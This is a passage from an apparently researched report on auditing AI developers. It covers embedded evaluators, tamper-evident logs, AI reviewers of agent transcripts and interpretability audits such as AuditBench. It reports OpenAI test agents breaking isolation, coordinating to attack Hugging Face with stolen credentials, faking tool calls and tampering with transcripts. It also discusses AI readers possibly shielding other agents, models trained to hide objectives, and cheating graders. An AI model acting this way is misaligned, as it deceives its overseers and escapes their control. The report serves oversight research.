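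Within a week, the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), with more than 100 signatories, set out what would make embedded evaluators' work credible. Anthropic published its terms with METR on October 15 (NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*). OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the Apollo terms in most detail.

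| | AI Evaluator Forum's conditions | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The same systems, data and tools as senior staff who assess similar risks | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, to check four claims about subversion |
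| Staff contact | Candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff | Staff can share information as they would with a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Redaction | Only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security and public safety | Narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly dispute a cut | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
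| Publication | Findings and evidence | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, with limits on what staff say |

Anthropic's terms come fairly close to the forum's. One exception is the model's architecture, which the company withholds because evaluators may also work for its competitors. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic generally tries to share even that, after an internal review, when a question depends on it. The METR team works separately from the rest of METR, including colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. These terms don't apply to all of Anthropic's evaluators. METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers, while SecureBio, a biosecurity group in the lowest, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

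An auditor's right to publish is worth less if the evidence has to stay secret. In its November assessment, METR had to withhold much of its evidence, but it was free to tell readers about the redactions.

The team's size is another weakness. METR has six people at Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory because they will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Krell works for a security vendor and has no inside knowledge of the arrangement, but the amount of activity to audit supports his point, since Anthropic's agents alone make more than a billion decisions a month.

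OpenAI's narrower terms partly avoid this problem. Apollo also has six people for four months, but only four claims to check. One is that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developer's intentions, and another is that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to do so. The team might well examine these claims thoroughly. But when the company and the evaluator agree on the questions beforehand, the evaluator is less likely to find a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

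The other three agreements differ a good deal. METR can set its own priorities, but its first alignment assessment is limited to OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (a form of training by trial and error). Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which specialises in examining the inside of models, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this sounds like contract work. It is closer to debugging than to an audit, although Goodfire also plans to publish findings.

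Critics objected mainly to the limits on talking to staff. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

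Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams, and that OpenAI describes METR's scope as "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.) Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators before the company fired him. He later called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" and said the company now wanted to drop it.

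OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that they can use an existing process to obtain its statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the access is deep and covers the most important tools for the claims in question.

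That may be true of the four claims, and nobody forced OpenAI to offer as much as it did. But the critics are right that this isn't employee-like access. Unlike Apollo's evaluators, an employee can read old messages and ask a colleague an awkward question without the company knowing in advance. An engineer who knows that a monitor has a blind spot may be willing to say so in private but not in front of a manager.

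### Fixes that nobody checked

OpenAI had tried closer access in the summer. CNA reported that METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine the company's internal monitoring from July 21 to August 11. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the researchers worked on company devices that never left the building.

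METR and Redwood found several vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. The public received only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The researchers had no right to disclose the redactions independently, though they expect more openness in future. OpenAI told them that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its live safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

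Unverified fixes are a general weakness of audits that end on a fixed date. An auditor's report of a fault describes the system before the repair, so afterward the reader again has only the company's word that the fault is gone. Someone has to test the repair, as with the hosting company's connection limit. An auditor could ask for a second visit in the contract, or for permission to run the same tests remotely a month later.

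### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays?

Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, though it admits the comparison isn't perfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't pick its examiner or set the examiner's terms, while Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them. Experts told Reuters, in the story NDTV carried, that this puts the evaluators' independence in doubt.

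The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to have no other significant business with the company they evaluate and to accept no reward that depends on their findings. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* goes further, stating that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access and free use of their models. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but the prospect of a future sale would still give Goodfire a reason to stay on good terms with potential buyers.

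An unpaid evaluator also faces pressure, because it needs the company to invite it back and could lose the access its work depends on if it writes a harsh report. The forum therefore asks for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and for funding that continues after an unwelcome finding. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts, to stop companies from seeking out the most lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States.

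These rules would also matter at the hosting company. If the company hires and pays the auditor, an auditor who finds too many unapproved changes may not get next year's contract. The insurer could pay instead, but it gains from a finding that lets it refuse a claim. Paying the auditor from a shared fund and having a third party choose the auditor would reduce both problems, though the hosting company and the insurer would first have to agree on the third party.

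### Access without giving everything away

Companies have real reasons to limit access. Someone who copies a model's weights has the whole product. Even a model's word probabilities can reveal secrets, and researchers have used them to work out a commercial model's size and part of its structure. Knowing how a safeguard works can help an attacker get round it. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic says that details of its computing power and training are commercially sensitive. An evaluator who works for several developers can also unintentionally carry ideas between them.

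Privacy is a separate problem. Records of an agent's work may contain customers' data, so customers should also have a say in whether the company shares them. The shops that use the hosting company, for example, never agreed to let an insurer read their order histories.

Ordinary security measures deal with much of this. Charnock and colleagues list temporary accounts that expire, access limited to what each person needs, logs of every file opened, and rooms where evaluators can read documents but not remove them. For white-box tests, a company can provide an interface that runs the auditor's calculations on the weights and returns only the results, which is all the access the probe in the lie-detection task would need.

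Some newer tools rely less on trust. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer where the auditor's program and the company's model can run together without either side being able to copy what the other has put in. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical certificate that a computation is correct, which others can check without seeing the data behind it. A company could publish a digital fingerprint of its weights and then prove that a model with that fingerprint produced a given answer to a given question. This would show whether an answer had been falsified. The probes in the second task scored only 0.50 at detecting falsified answers when they were given only the final answers.

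Neither tool is ready for routine use on the largest models. Charnock and colleagues say both probably have to become more efficient, and that enclaves still need everyone involved to be online at the same time. A proof also covers only the answer it comes with. If the hosting company proves which model produced its answers to the auditor but not which model made its agents' everyday decisions, it could run a different model for customers.

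Brundage and colleagues also suggest having an AI model read material that is too sensitive to share and summarize it for the auditor. This might be the only practical way to cover millions of documents. But the model could miss something important, and if the company supplies the model, the auditor would again be relying on the company.

### What the law can require

Companies grant most of this access voluntarily and can end it when the findings become uncomfortable. OpenAI says in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that its assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but the accord is also voluntary.

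The European Union has stronger powers. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model to investigate systemic risks, or when the provider's documents don't show whether it has complied with the law. The Commission can request access through an interface or by other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint independent experts. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could use these powers from August 2, 2026. They don't give customers or insurers a right of access.

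American rules are patchier. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. These audits resemble the fairness task, where an auditor can do well with outputs alone. California's law on companion chatbots for children, which the governor approved on September 10, 2026, also calls for audits or related assessments, according to Goyal and colleagues. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House on July 23, would set audit requirements for frontier AI companies.

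California's SB 53 covers frontier developers but requires them to report only "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk. Goyal and colleagues note that the law didn't require OpenAI to report its agents' July breach of Hugging Face, partly because the definition leaves out what a model does during an evaluation. Outsiders learned about the agents' behaviour from the companies' disclosures and an investigation that OpenAI agreed to host.

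None of these laws would help the shop's insurer, since the hosting company neither develops frontier models nor uses its agents to hire people. The insurer's best tool is its contract, which can make cover conditional on the hosting company keeping the agents' records and letting an auditor read them. The contract wouldn't bind the AI developer that holds the weights, so the hosting company would have to negotiate any access to the weights when it rents the model.

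## How can people review the records of thousands of agents?

If each change has its own transcript, an auditor with the right to read the hosting company's records would have 70,000 transcripts to review after 70 days, far more than one person can read. The auditor also has to know that the records contain the right information and that nobody has altered them.

### What a usable record holds

An auditor who reads "limit changed to 200" in a log learns what happened to the shop's database but not why. To find out, the auditor needs the agent's inputs, including the playbook and the monitoring data. The record also has to name the exact version of the model, because the developer may have replaced it since. It has to include every tool call and its result, too. If the monitoring tool returned an average of 120 connections, the auditor can see that the agent reasoned sensibly from the wrong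 number.

Permissions are easy to leave out of the record. If the agent had permission to change every database, the company may have given it too much power, but the problem is much more serious if the agent got in with another program's password. Permissions change over time, so the record should list those the agent had when it acted.

The record also has to link agents to each other. Suppose a second agent passed on the peak figure for the wrong database. If the message has an identifier that appears in both agents' transcripts, the auditor can trace the figure back to the sender. Each action also needs a timestamp from a clock that the agents can't change.

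### How a chain of hashes exposes tampering

A company that has lost a customer's orders has a motive to edit its log. Engineers can make such edits detectable with a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces a code of 64 characters. The same text always gives the same code, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 code.

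The logging software computes a code for the first entry and stores it. It then joins that code to the second entry, computes a code for the two together, and continues in the same way:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function and hₙ is the code stored with entry n. Suppose entry 400 records the change from 500 to 200, and a manager later edits "200" to "450". An auditor who recomputes the code for entry 400 will find it no longer matches the stored one. If the manager replaces that code too, entry 401 stops matching, because its code depended on the old one. To hide the edit, the manager would have to recompute every later code, but a laptop can do that in seconds.

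The chain therefore offers little protection until someone outside the company holds a copy of a recent code. If the company sends the latest code to the insurer every hour, the manager can't rewrite earlier entries without contradicting the insurer's copy. The manager can still rewrite entries made since the last delivery, which at 1,000 changes a day is up to about 42 entries.

Matching codes don't prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the log is complete. If an agent changes a database through a route that the logging software doesn't monitor, the action never enters the chain and every code still matches. The auditor can look for such gaps by comparing the log with a record kept by a different machine. If the databases list 1,003 changes on a day when the agents' log has 1,000, the other three changes need an explanation. This comparison is much weaker if the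 agents can write to both records.

### The EU's logging duty

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring or running critical infrastructure, must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the systems in use. The Act generally requires providers and the organisations using the systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. It sets few requirements for what the logs must contain, except for remote biometric identification, and doesn't require a hash chain.

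The duty was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law in force since July 27 has postponed the high-risk rules. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as toys. The hosting company's agents probably fall outside the rules unless they serve as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure, so the insurer still needs its contract.

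### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, reviewed the records. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and used roughly $400,000 of free credit for OpenAI's models.

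METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions beforehand. Six covered the models involved, the agents' instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any attempts at concealment, and how the agents worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test had contributed. The test had contributed, because many of its tasks could not be solved in the permitted way, which led agents to look for ways to cheat.

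A fixed list of questions made the work manageable, but it left out whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, although its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and compromised more of its own systems after July 13. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* points out that the report may therefore be incomplete.

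The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask for data. They first worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of a break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face. To find out how much this selection had missed, they took a random sample of 100 messages from the board. Fifteen were about the attack, but the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

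For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied every transcript from the test between July 7 and July 13 that contained the message board's address. This brought the total to about 1,300. This rule was better because a search for signs of a break-in misses any that nobody thought to look for.

The investigators then had an AI agent trace another 100 random messages. It found the exact action that produced 93 of them and a likely author for six more. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set wrote "well over 95%" of the messages. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, because even with 99 of 100 messages traced, the true share could be as low as about 95%. The investigators also estimate that the transcripts contain only a little over 90% of the activity on the board, because many have gaps or end early.

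The transcripts didn't give times for individual actions either, so the investigators had to estimate them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When they tested this method, the median error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours.

### What the AI readers did

Most of the 1,300 transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Suppose the average was two million, or about 1.5 million words. At 250 words a minute, one transcript would take 100 hours to read, and all of them would take 130,000 hours. Three people working 12 hours a day for six days have 216 hours in total, enough to read two transcripts. Wijk and colleagues call a similar investigation without AI "completely infeasible" in the time they had.

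Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. In each of twelve sweeps, the model read every transcript in pieces, looking for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or tampering with transcripts. It listed the most relevant entries, explained what was happening in each, and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, searched some of the transcripts for context, and wrote a report.

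The investigators checked this work by reading many of the messages and selected parts of the transcripts. The AI readers chose most of these parts, OpenAI's researchers suggested some, and others were picked at random. The investigators also questioned nine of those researchers and checked 20 of the reconstructed times against OpenAI's records. But the AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and for three of the twelve sweeps the investigators didn't have time to read and use much of it.

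Even with nearly complete transcripts, reviewers couldn't establish how much agents had tampered with the evidence. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained faked tool calls, in which the transcript showed a false result or the computer ran a different command from the one recorded. All the fakes they found were small, obvious tests, but a skilful fake might leave no trace. The reviewers also couldn't rule out that agents had edited or deleted messages on the board, because OpenAI copied it on July 20, after agents had gained administrator rights.

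A hash chain could have helped with the message board if someone had stored its codes where the agents couldn't reach them. It wouldn't have exposed the fake tool calls, because those records were already false when the software wrote them.

### Credulous readers

Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told The Indian Express that the main problem with the AI analysis was that "it was very credulous". The AI readers often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, and the AI reader didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI reader to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too bad, since the agent had approval from other agents on the message board, which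 were also involved in the attack.

One likely reason is that a transcript is mostly the agent's own account of what it is doing, with a justification for each step. That account can mislead a human reader too, but Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

Some other errors were simpler. One AI reader left a lot of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The sweep for tampering missed several cases known to the investigators. Estimates also depended on the criteria used. The main sweep found that at least 20% of agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier estimates came to about 50% using looser criteria that also counted some other ways of cheating the scorer.

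The investigators also had to consider whether the AI readers were deceiving them. GPT-5.6 Sol ran about 5% of the agents in the attack, and an unreleased research model ran nearly all the others. The AI readers could have protected those agents by leaving out the worst passages, which the investigators would then probably never have seen. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies but aren't confident they would have detected one. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood, saw no strong reason to expect sabotage this time but thinks that will probably change.

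Other results from 2026 also suggest caution, although none comes from quite the same task. Goyal and colleagues' lie-detecting probes did much worse on new kinds of lie. Bi and colleagues' agents were good at finding faulty components, but they read server data, which doesn't include a justification for every action. Anthropic's figures for its automated reviewer include how many transcripts it flags, but not how many bad ones it misses.

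Companies may have little choice but to use AI to read these records. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee on September 30 that agents often work too fast and do too much for people to supervise them in detail (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*).

### Finding 70 bad transcripts among 70,000

One of the twelve sweeps looked for agents that had tried, or considered trying, to warn people about the cheating or the attack. It flagged ten cases, but only three to six were real, and none of those agents went on to warn anyone. As with the lie-detecting probes, when the behaviour is this rare, most of the flags can be false even if the reader is fairly accurate.

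Suppose 70 of the hosting company's 70,000 transcripts, or 0.1%, are bad. An AI reader catches 95% of the bad ones, or about 67, and wrongly flags 2% of the 69,930 good ones, or about 1,400. An engineer then receives about 1,465 flagged transcripts, and only about one in 22 of them is bad.

In general, if b is the share of transcripts that are bad, c the share of bad ones that the reader catches, and f the share of good ones that it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are correct is

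bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

For the hosting company, 4.5% of flags are correct. Raising the catch rate from 95% to 100% would increase that share only to 4.8%, while halving the false-alarm rate to 1% would increase it to 8.7%. The reader is still useful because it reduces the checking to 244 hours at ten minutes per flagged transcript, or about six weeks for one person.

The company could add a second AI reader with the same accuracy, preferably from a different developer. If people check only the transcripts that both readers flag, they have far fewer to read but miss more of the bad ones. If they instead check every transcript that either reader flags, they miss almost nothing but have nearly twice as many to read as with one reader.

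| What people check | Transcripts to check | Bad ones found | Bad ones missed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags from one reader | 1,465 | 67 | 3 or 4 | 244 hours |
| Flagged by both, independent errors | 91 | 63 | 7 | 15 hours |
| Flagged by both, second reader repeats 30% of the first's false alarms | 483 | 63 | 7 | 80 hours |
| Flagged by either, independent errors | 2,839 | 70 | Fewer than 1 | 473 hours |

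Models often share mistakes, so the third row is more realistic than the second. Two credulous readers might also accept the same bad excuse, which would make the last row look too good as well. A reasonable compromise is to check the transcripts that both readers flag first, then those that only one flags, starting with the changes that could do the most damage.

All these figures assume that the company knows its reader catches 95% of bad transcripts. To test that, people have to read some of the 68,535 that the first reader didn't flag. Suppose they read 3,000 at random, which takes 500 hours, and find nothing wrong. The unflagged transcripts could still include up to about 68 bad ones (at 95% confidence), so the reader might be catching only half. When bad transcripts are this rare, random samples can't confirm that a reader is very good, although they can show that it is very poor.

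An easier test is to mix in 100 transcripts that the company already knows are bad. If the AI reader flags 95 of them, its true catch rate for transcripts of that kind is probably between 89% and 98%. But this test only covers faults that somebody has thought of. The main reason for people to read random unflagged transcripts is to find other kinds of fault. Once they find one, they can have the AI reader search all 70,000 transcripts for it.

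Similarly, the first search for deception by investigators at OpenAI missed the faked tool calls. They came across some only while following up on that search's results. They then searched specifically for tampering, which led them to the 96 transcripts.

### Finding out why it happened

Even a perfect reading of the transcripts would show only what the agents did and what reasons they wrote down. METR wants investigations to go further, and it published a proposal on July 28, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of incidents in which agents act against the intentions of their users or developers. Companies would investigate the most serious incidents in depth, and independent researchers would lead the investigations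 or at least review them thoroughly. In a May report, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions.

Investigators would first establish which models and safeguards were involved, how the agents reasoned, and whether they might do something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in training, checking whether particular rounds of reinforcement learning had rewarded the behaviour and whether it had appeared suddenly. They would also ask whether the developer's planned fix would remove the cause.

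METR wants investigators to be able to run the models in similar situations, see complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. It also suggests ablation tests, which remove part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. This is like raising the shop's connection limit to see whether the timeouts stop, but far more expensive. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so it suggests a narrower one first to give the public the basic facts sooner.

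The August investigation was closer to that narrower version. Training was outside its scope, and the investigators couldn't run the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. METR is now investigating similar incidents at Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, legal experts at the Institute for Law & AI, want a federal agency that could compel companies to provide documents and testimony. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that their model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. Aircraft operators have to preserve wreckage and records for the board, and a similar duty for AI companies would make it illegal to delete logs before investigators arrive.

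An agency with such legal powers wouldn't depend on developers' invitations, so its investigators also wouldn't have a worry admitted to by Wijk and colleagues. While editing their report and negotiating redactions, Wijk and colleagues knew it might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. This affected some of their decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

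## What can be learned from inside the model?

An auditor with white-box access doesn't have to rely on the reasons an agent wrote down, and can also record the computation behind them as activations, a long list of numbers for each token at each layer. Unlike the model's weights, activations change with every input. To check whether the hosting company's agent took a shop's Friday sale into account, an auditor would look for a sign of it in the activations.

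A model computes too many internal numbers for people to read directly. One with 80 layers and 8,000 numbers per token in each layer produces 640 million numbers while reading a 1,000-token report. Researchers usually find that a concept such as "a sale begins on Friday" is spread across many numbers rather than held in a single one. They call the particular weighted combination that represents it a direction.

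### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is the simplest tool. In its basic form, it multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

To build a lie-detecting probe, the auditor might collect 500 reports in which an agent hid a failed job and 500 honest ones, and adjust the probe's weights until the dishonest reports score higher. The result is a correlation, so if the dishonest reports were also longer, the probe may have learned to detect length. The probes that Goyal and colleagues trained to detect lies may have had a similar problem, since they did much worse on new kinds of lie.

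Probes find only what somebody has thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that splits activations into simpler features without a list of labelled examples. It rewrites an activation a as a set of feature strengths f, then uses those to rebuild the activation as closely as it can. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

where â is the rebuilt activation. The first part is large when the copy is poor, the second is large when many features are active at once, and λ sets the balance between them. There may be tens of thousands of features, with only a small number active on any one token, and many of them respond to something people can name, such as AI regulation. A person or another AI model names each feature by reading the texts that activate it. This is also correlation, because a feature can be active without affecting what the model does next.

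Steering tests for cause. Researchers record activations for pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as honest and dishonest answers, and subtract one set from the other to get a direction v. They then add some amount of it while the model is running:

a′ = a + αv

If the model's answer changes when researchers add a direction, the addition caused the change, but that doesn't prove the direction was responsible for the original answer. Removing the direction, which is called ablation, tests this more directly. If a behaviour then stops, the model probably needed the direction to produce it, although the removal may also have damaged something else.

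Other methods put activations into words. The logit lens takes activations from a middle layer and applies the model's final step, which turns them into scores for words. An activation oracle is a second language model trained to answer questions about the first one's activations in ordinary sentences. Oracles are the easiest of these tools to use, but their answers can be fluent and still wrong, and even a correct answer shows only what information the activations contained.

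### The hidden objective

Researchers need models with known faults to test whether these tools work. In an auditing game, one team trains a fault into a model and other teams try to work out what it is. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., March 2025) describes the best-known game. The researchers trained a model, partly on invented documents, to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it not to reveal this objective.

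*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one auditing game, three of the four teams found what they were looking for. The team limited to ordinary queries failed. Goyal and colleagues also cite this game, but the result alone doesn't show how much of the other teams' success came from the weights and how much from the training data.

In July 2025, Anthropic replaced the human teams with AI agents, so it could repeat the game many times with different tools. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that tools for reading activations and a search of the training data by meaning were both key to winning. Activations were therefore useful, but a win without the training data would have been stronger evidence for them. In one example, the agent used activations to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed the guess with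 further checks.

A single agent found the hidden objective only 13% of the time, and it often failed because it fixated on an early idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. If ten agents each had an independent 13% chance, at least one would succeed 75% of the time, but somebody would still have to recognise the right answer. The 42% may overstate the agent's ability, since Anthropic had used the same game to develop it.

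Anthropic also built an agent that designs tests for a named behaviour. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it. Another agent held hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. In the process it produced many suspicious transcripts that a person then had to review.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

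A single hidden objective gives little basis for choosing tools. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench from 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 behaviours. One version gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and another passes impossible programming tests by writing the expected answers into the code. The team planted each behaviour in some versions with example conversations and in others with documents describing it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. The method that also penalised confessions directly worked better.

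An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and usually had one extra tool. At the end of each run it submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Reads or changes activations? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with varied prompts | No | 58.0% |
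| Writing the user's next message, with varied prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with varied prompts | No | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing agent | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools take the model out of its usual role, in which it has learned to withhold information. They worked well only when a second AI model wrote a wide range of prompts for them. When the investigating agent had to write its own prompts, these tools did no better than chat, partly because the agent often didn't use them. In two thirds of the runs where text continuation was available, the agent never tried it.

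Activation tools raised success rates on some models and lowered them on others. When models had learned the behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confessing, the five activation tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. The hardest group of models had learned the behaviour from example conversations and received the stronger training. On these, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

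Looking inside a model could help a lot in individual cases. One set of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. Chat alone exposed this scepticism in one of them in 1 of 16 runs. Adding a sparse autoencoder raised that to 8, because features related to regulation suggested what to ask about, and an activation oracle exposed it in 14. But writing the start of the model's answer exposed it in 15 runs, without any access to activations.

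The agent often failed to use the available evidence. For the model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. Steering models towards honesty had a worse effect, because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time on those faults.

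AuditBench measures how well one fairly small model uses these tools, and a human expert or a stronger agent might use them better. The ten guesses make the task easier than a real audit, in which nobody confirms which guess was right. The results don't contradict the large benefit from hidden layers in the lie-detection experiment by Goyal and colleagues, because those probes had labelled examples and a known question, whereas AuditBench's agents had to work out what the question was.

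### Are natural faults harder to find?

Results from planted faults may not carry over to real models, whose faults nobody planted. Brief extra training on one topic may leave an obvious mark on the activations, while a tendency that emerged over months of ordinary training may be spread more thinly. Sheshadri and colleagues cite supporting work by Minder and colleagues, who found that such narrow training changes a small part of the model's internal representations in a way researchers can read.

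They answer, in part, that without a planted fault researchers don't know what the auditor missed, so they can't calculate a success rate. They also used different training methods so that a tool couldn't succeed by detecting the traces of just one, and they trained the models not to confess because a real deceptive model wouldn't. But they concede that their models may be easier to audit than natural ones, and Anthropic conceded something similar about its own games. Another reason for caution is that the success rate, averaged over the tools, was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, though the groups differed only in how they were trained.

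*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) tested the tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. An AI agent read 30 answers to each of many prompts and picked out anything unexpected, such as a strange coding mistake. It then tried to explain each case by editing the prompt and measuring whether the behaviour became more or less common. For example, if misleading parameter names seem to have caused the mistake, renaming them should prevent it. Engineers use the same method when they raise a connection limit and lower it again to confirm that it caused a timeout.

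The researchers used the results of these experiments to check predictions. They showed a second AI model the transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some of these predictors could also make five requests to a tool that reads activations. The researchers chose three tools that had helped in earlier auditing games: an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, and a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words.

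None of the three tools did better than reading the transcript. This held for two target models and three families of predictor, and attempts to get the predictors to use the tools better didn't help. In the parameter-names case, the tool's output did lead the predictor to the right cause, but other outputs were irrelevant or misleading, which cancelled out the benefit. The outputs almost always mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never included the information the predictor needed, that one caused the other.

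This supports the objection fairly strongly. Karvonen's three co-authors work at Anthropic, which relies on such tools, so they had little reason to want this result. But the task differs from an auditing game, because the predictor already knew about the behaviour and only had to judge its cause. Karvonen and colleagues also note that most of their cases were simple, and that a more complex act, such as writing code to fool a grader, might leave a clearer trace. They don't find that very reassuring, because tools that fail on simple faults with checkable causes are not an obvious choice when nobody can check the answer.

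### What the tools add to a real assessment

AI developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its abilities and risks. Karvonen and colleagues say that Anthropic often uses activation tools for its cards, mostly to support claims about what a model believed. For example, Anthropic wrote in one recent card that "the model knew its cleanup code was concealing misbehavior". A transcript might show the cleanup but not whether the model understood what it was hiding, so the claim is useful if it is correct.

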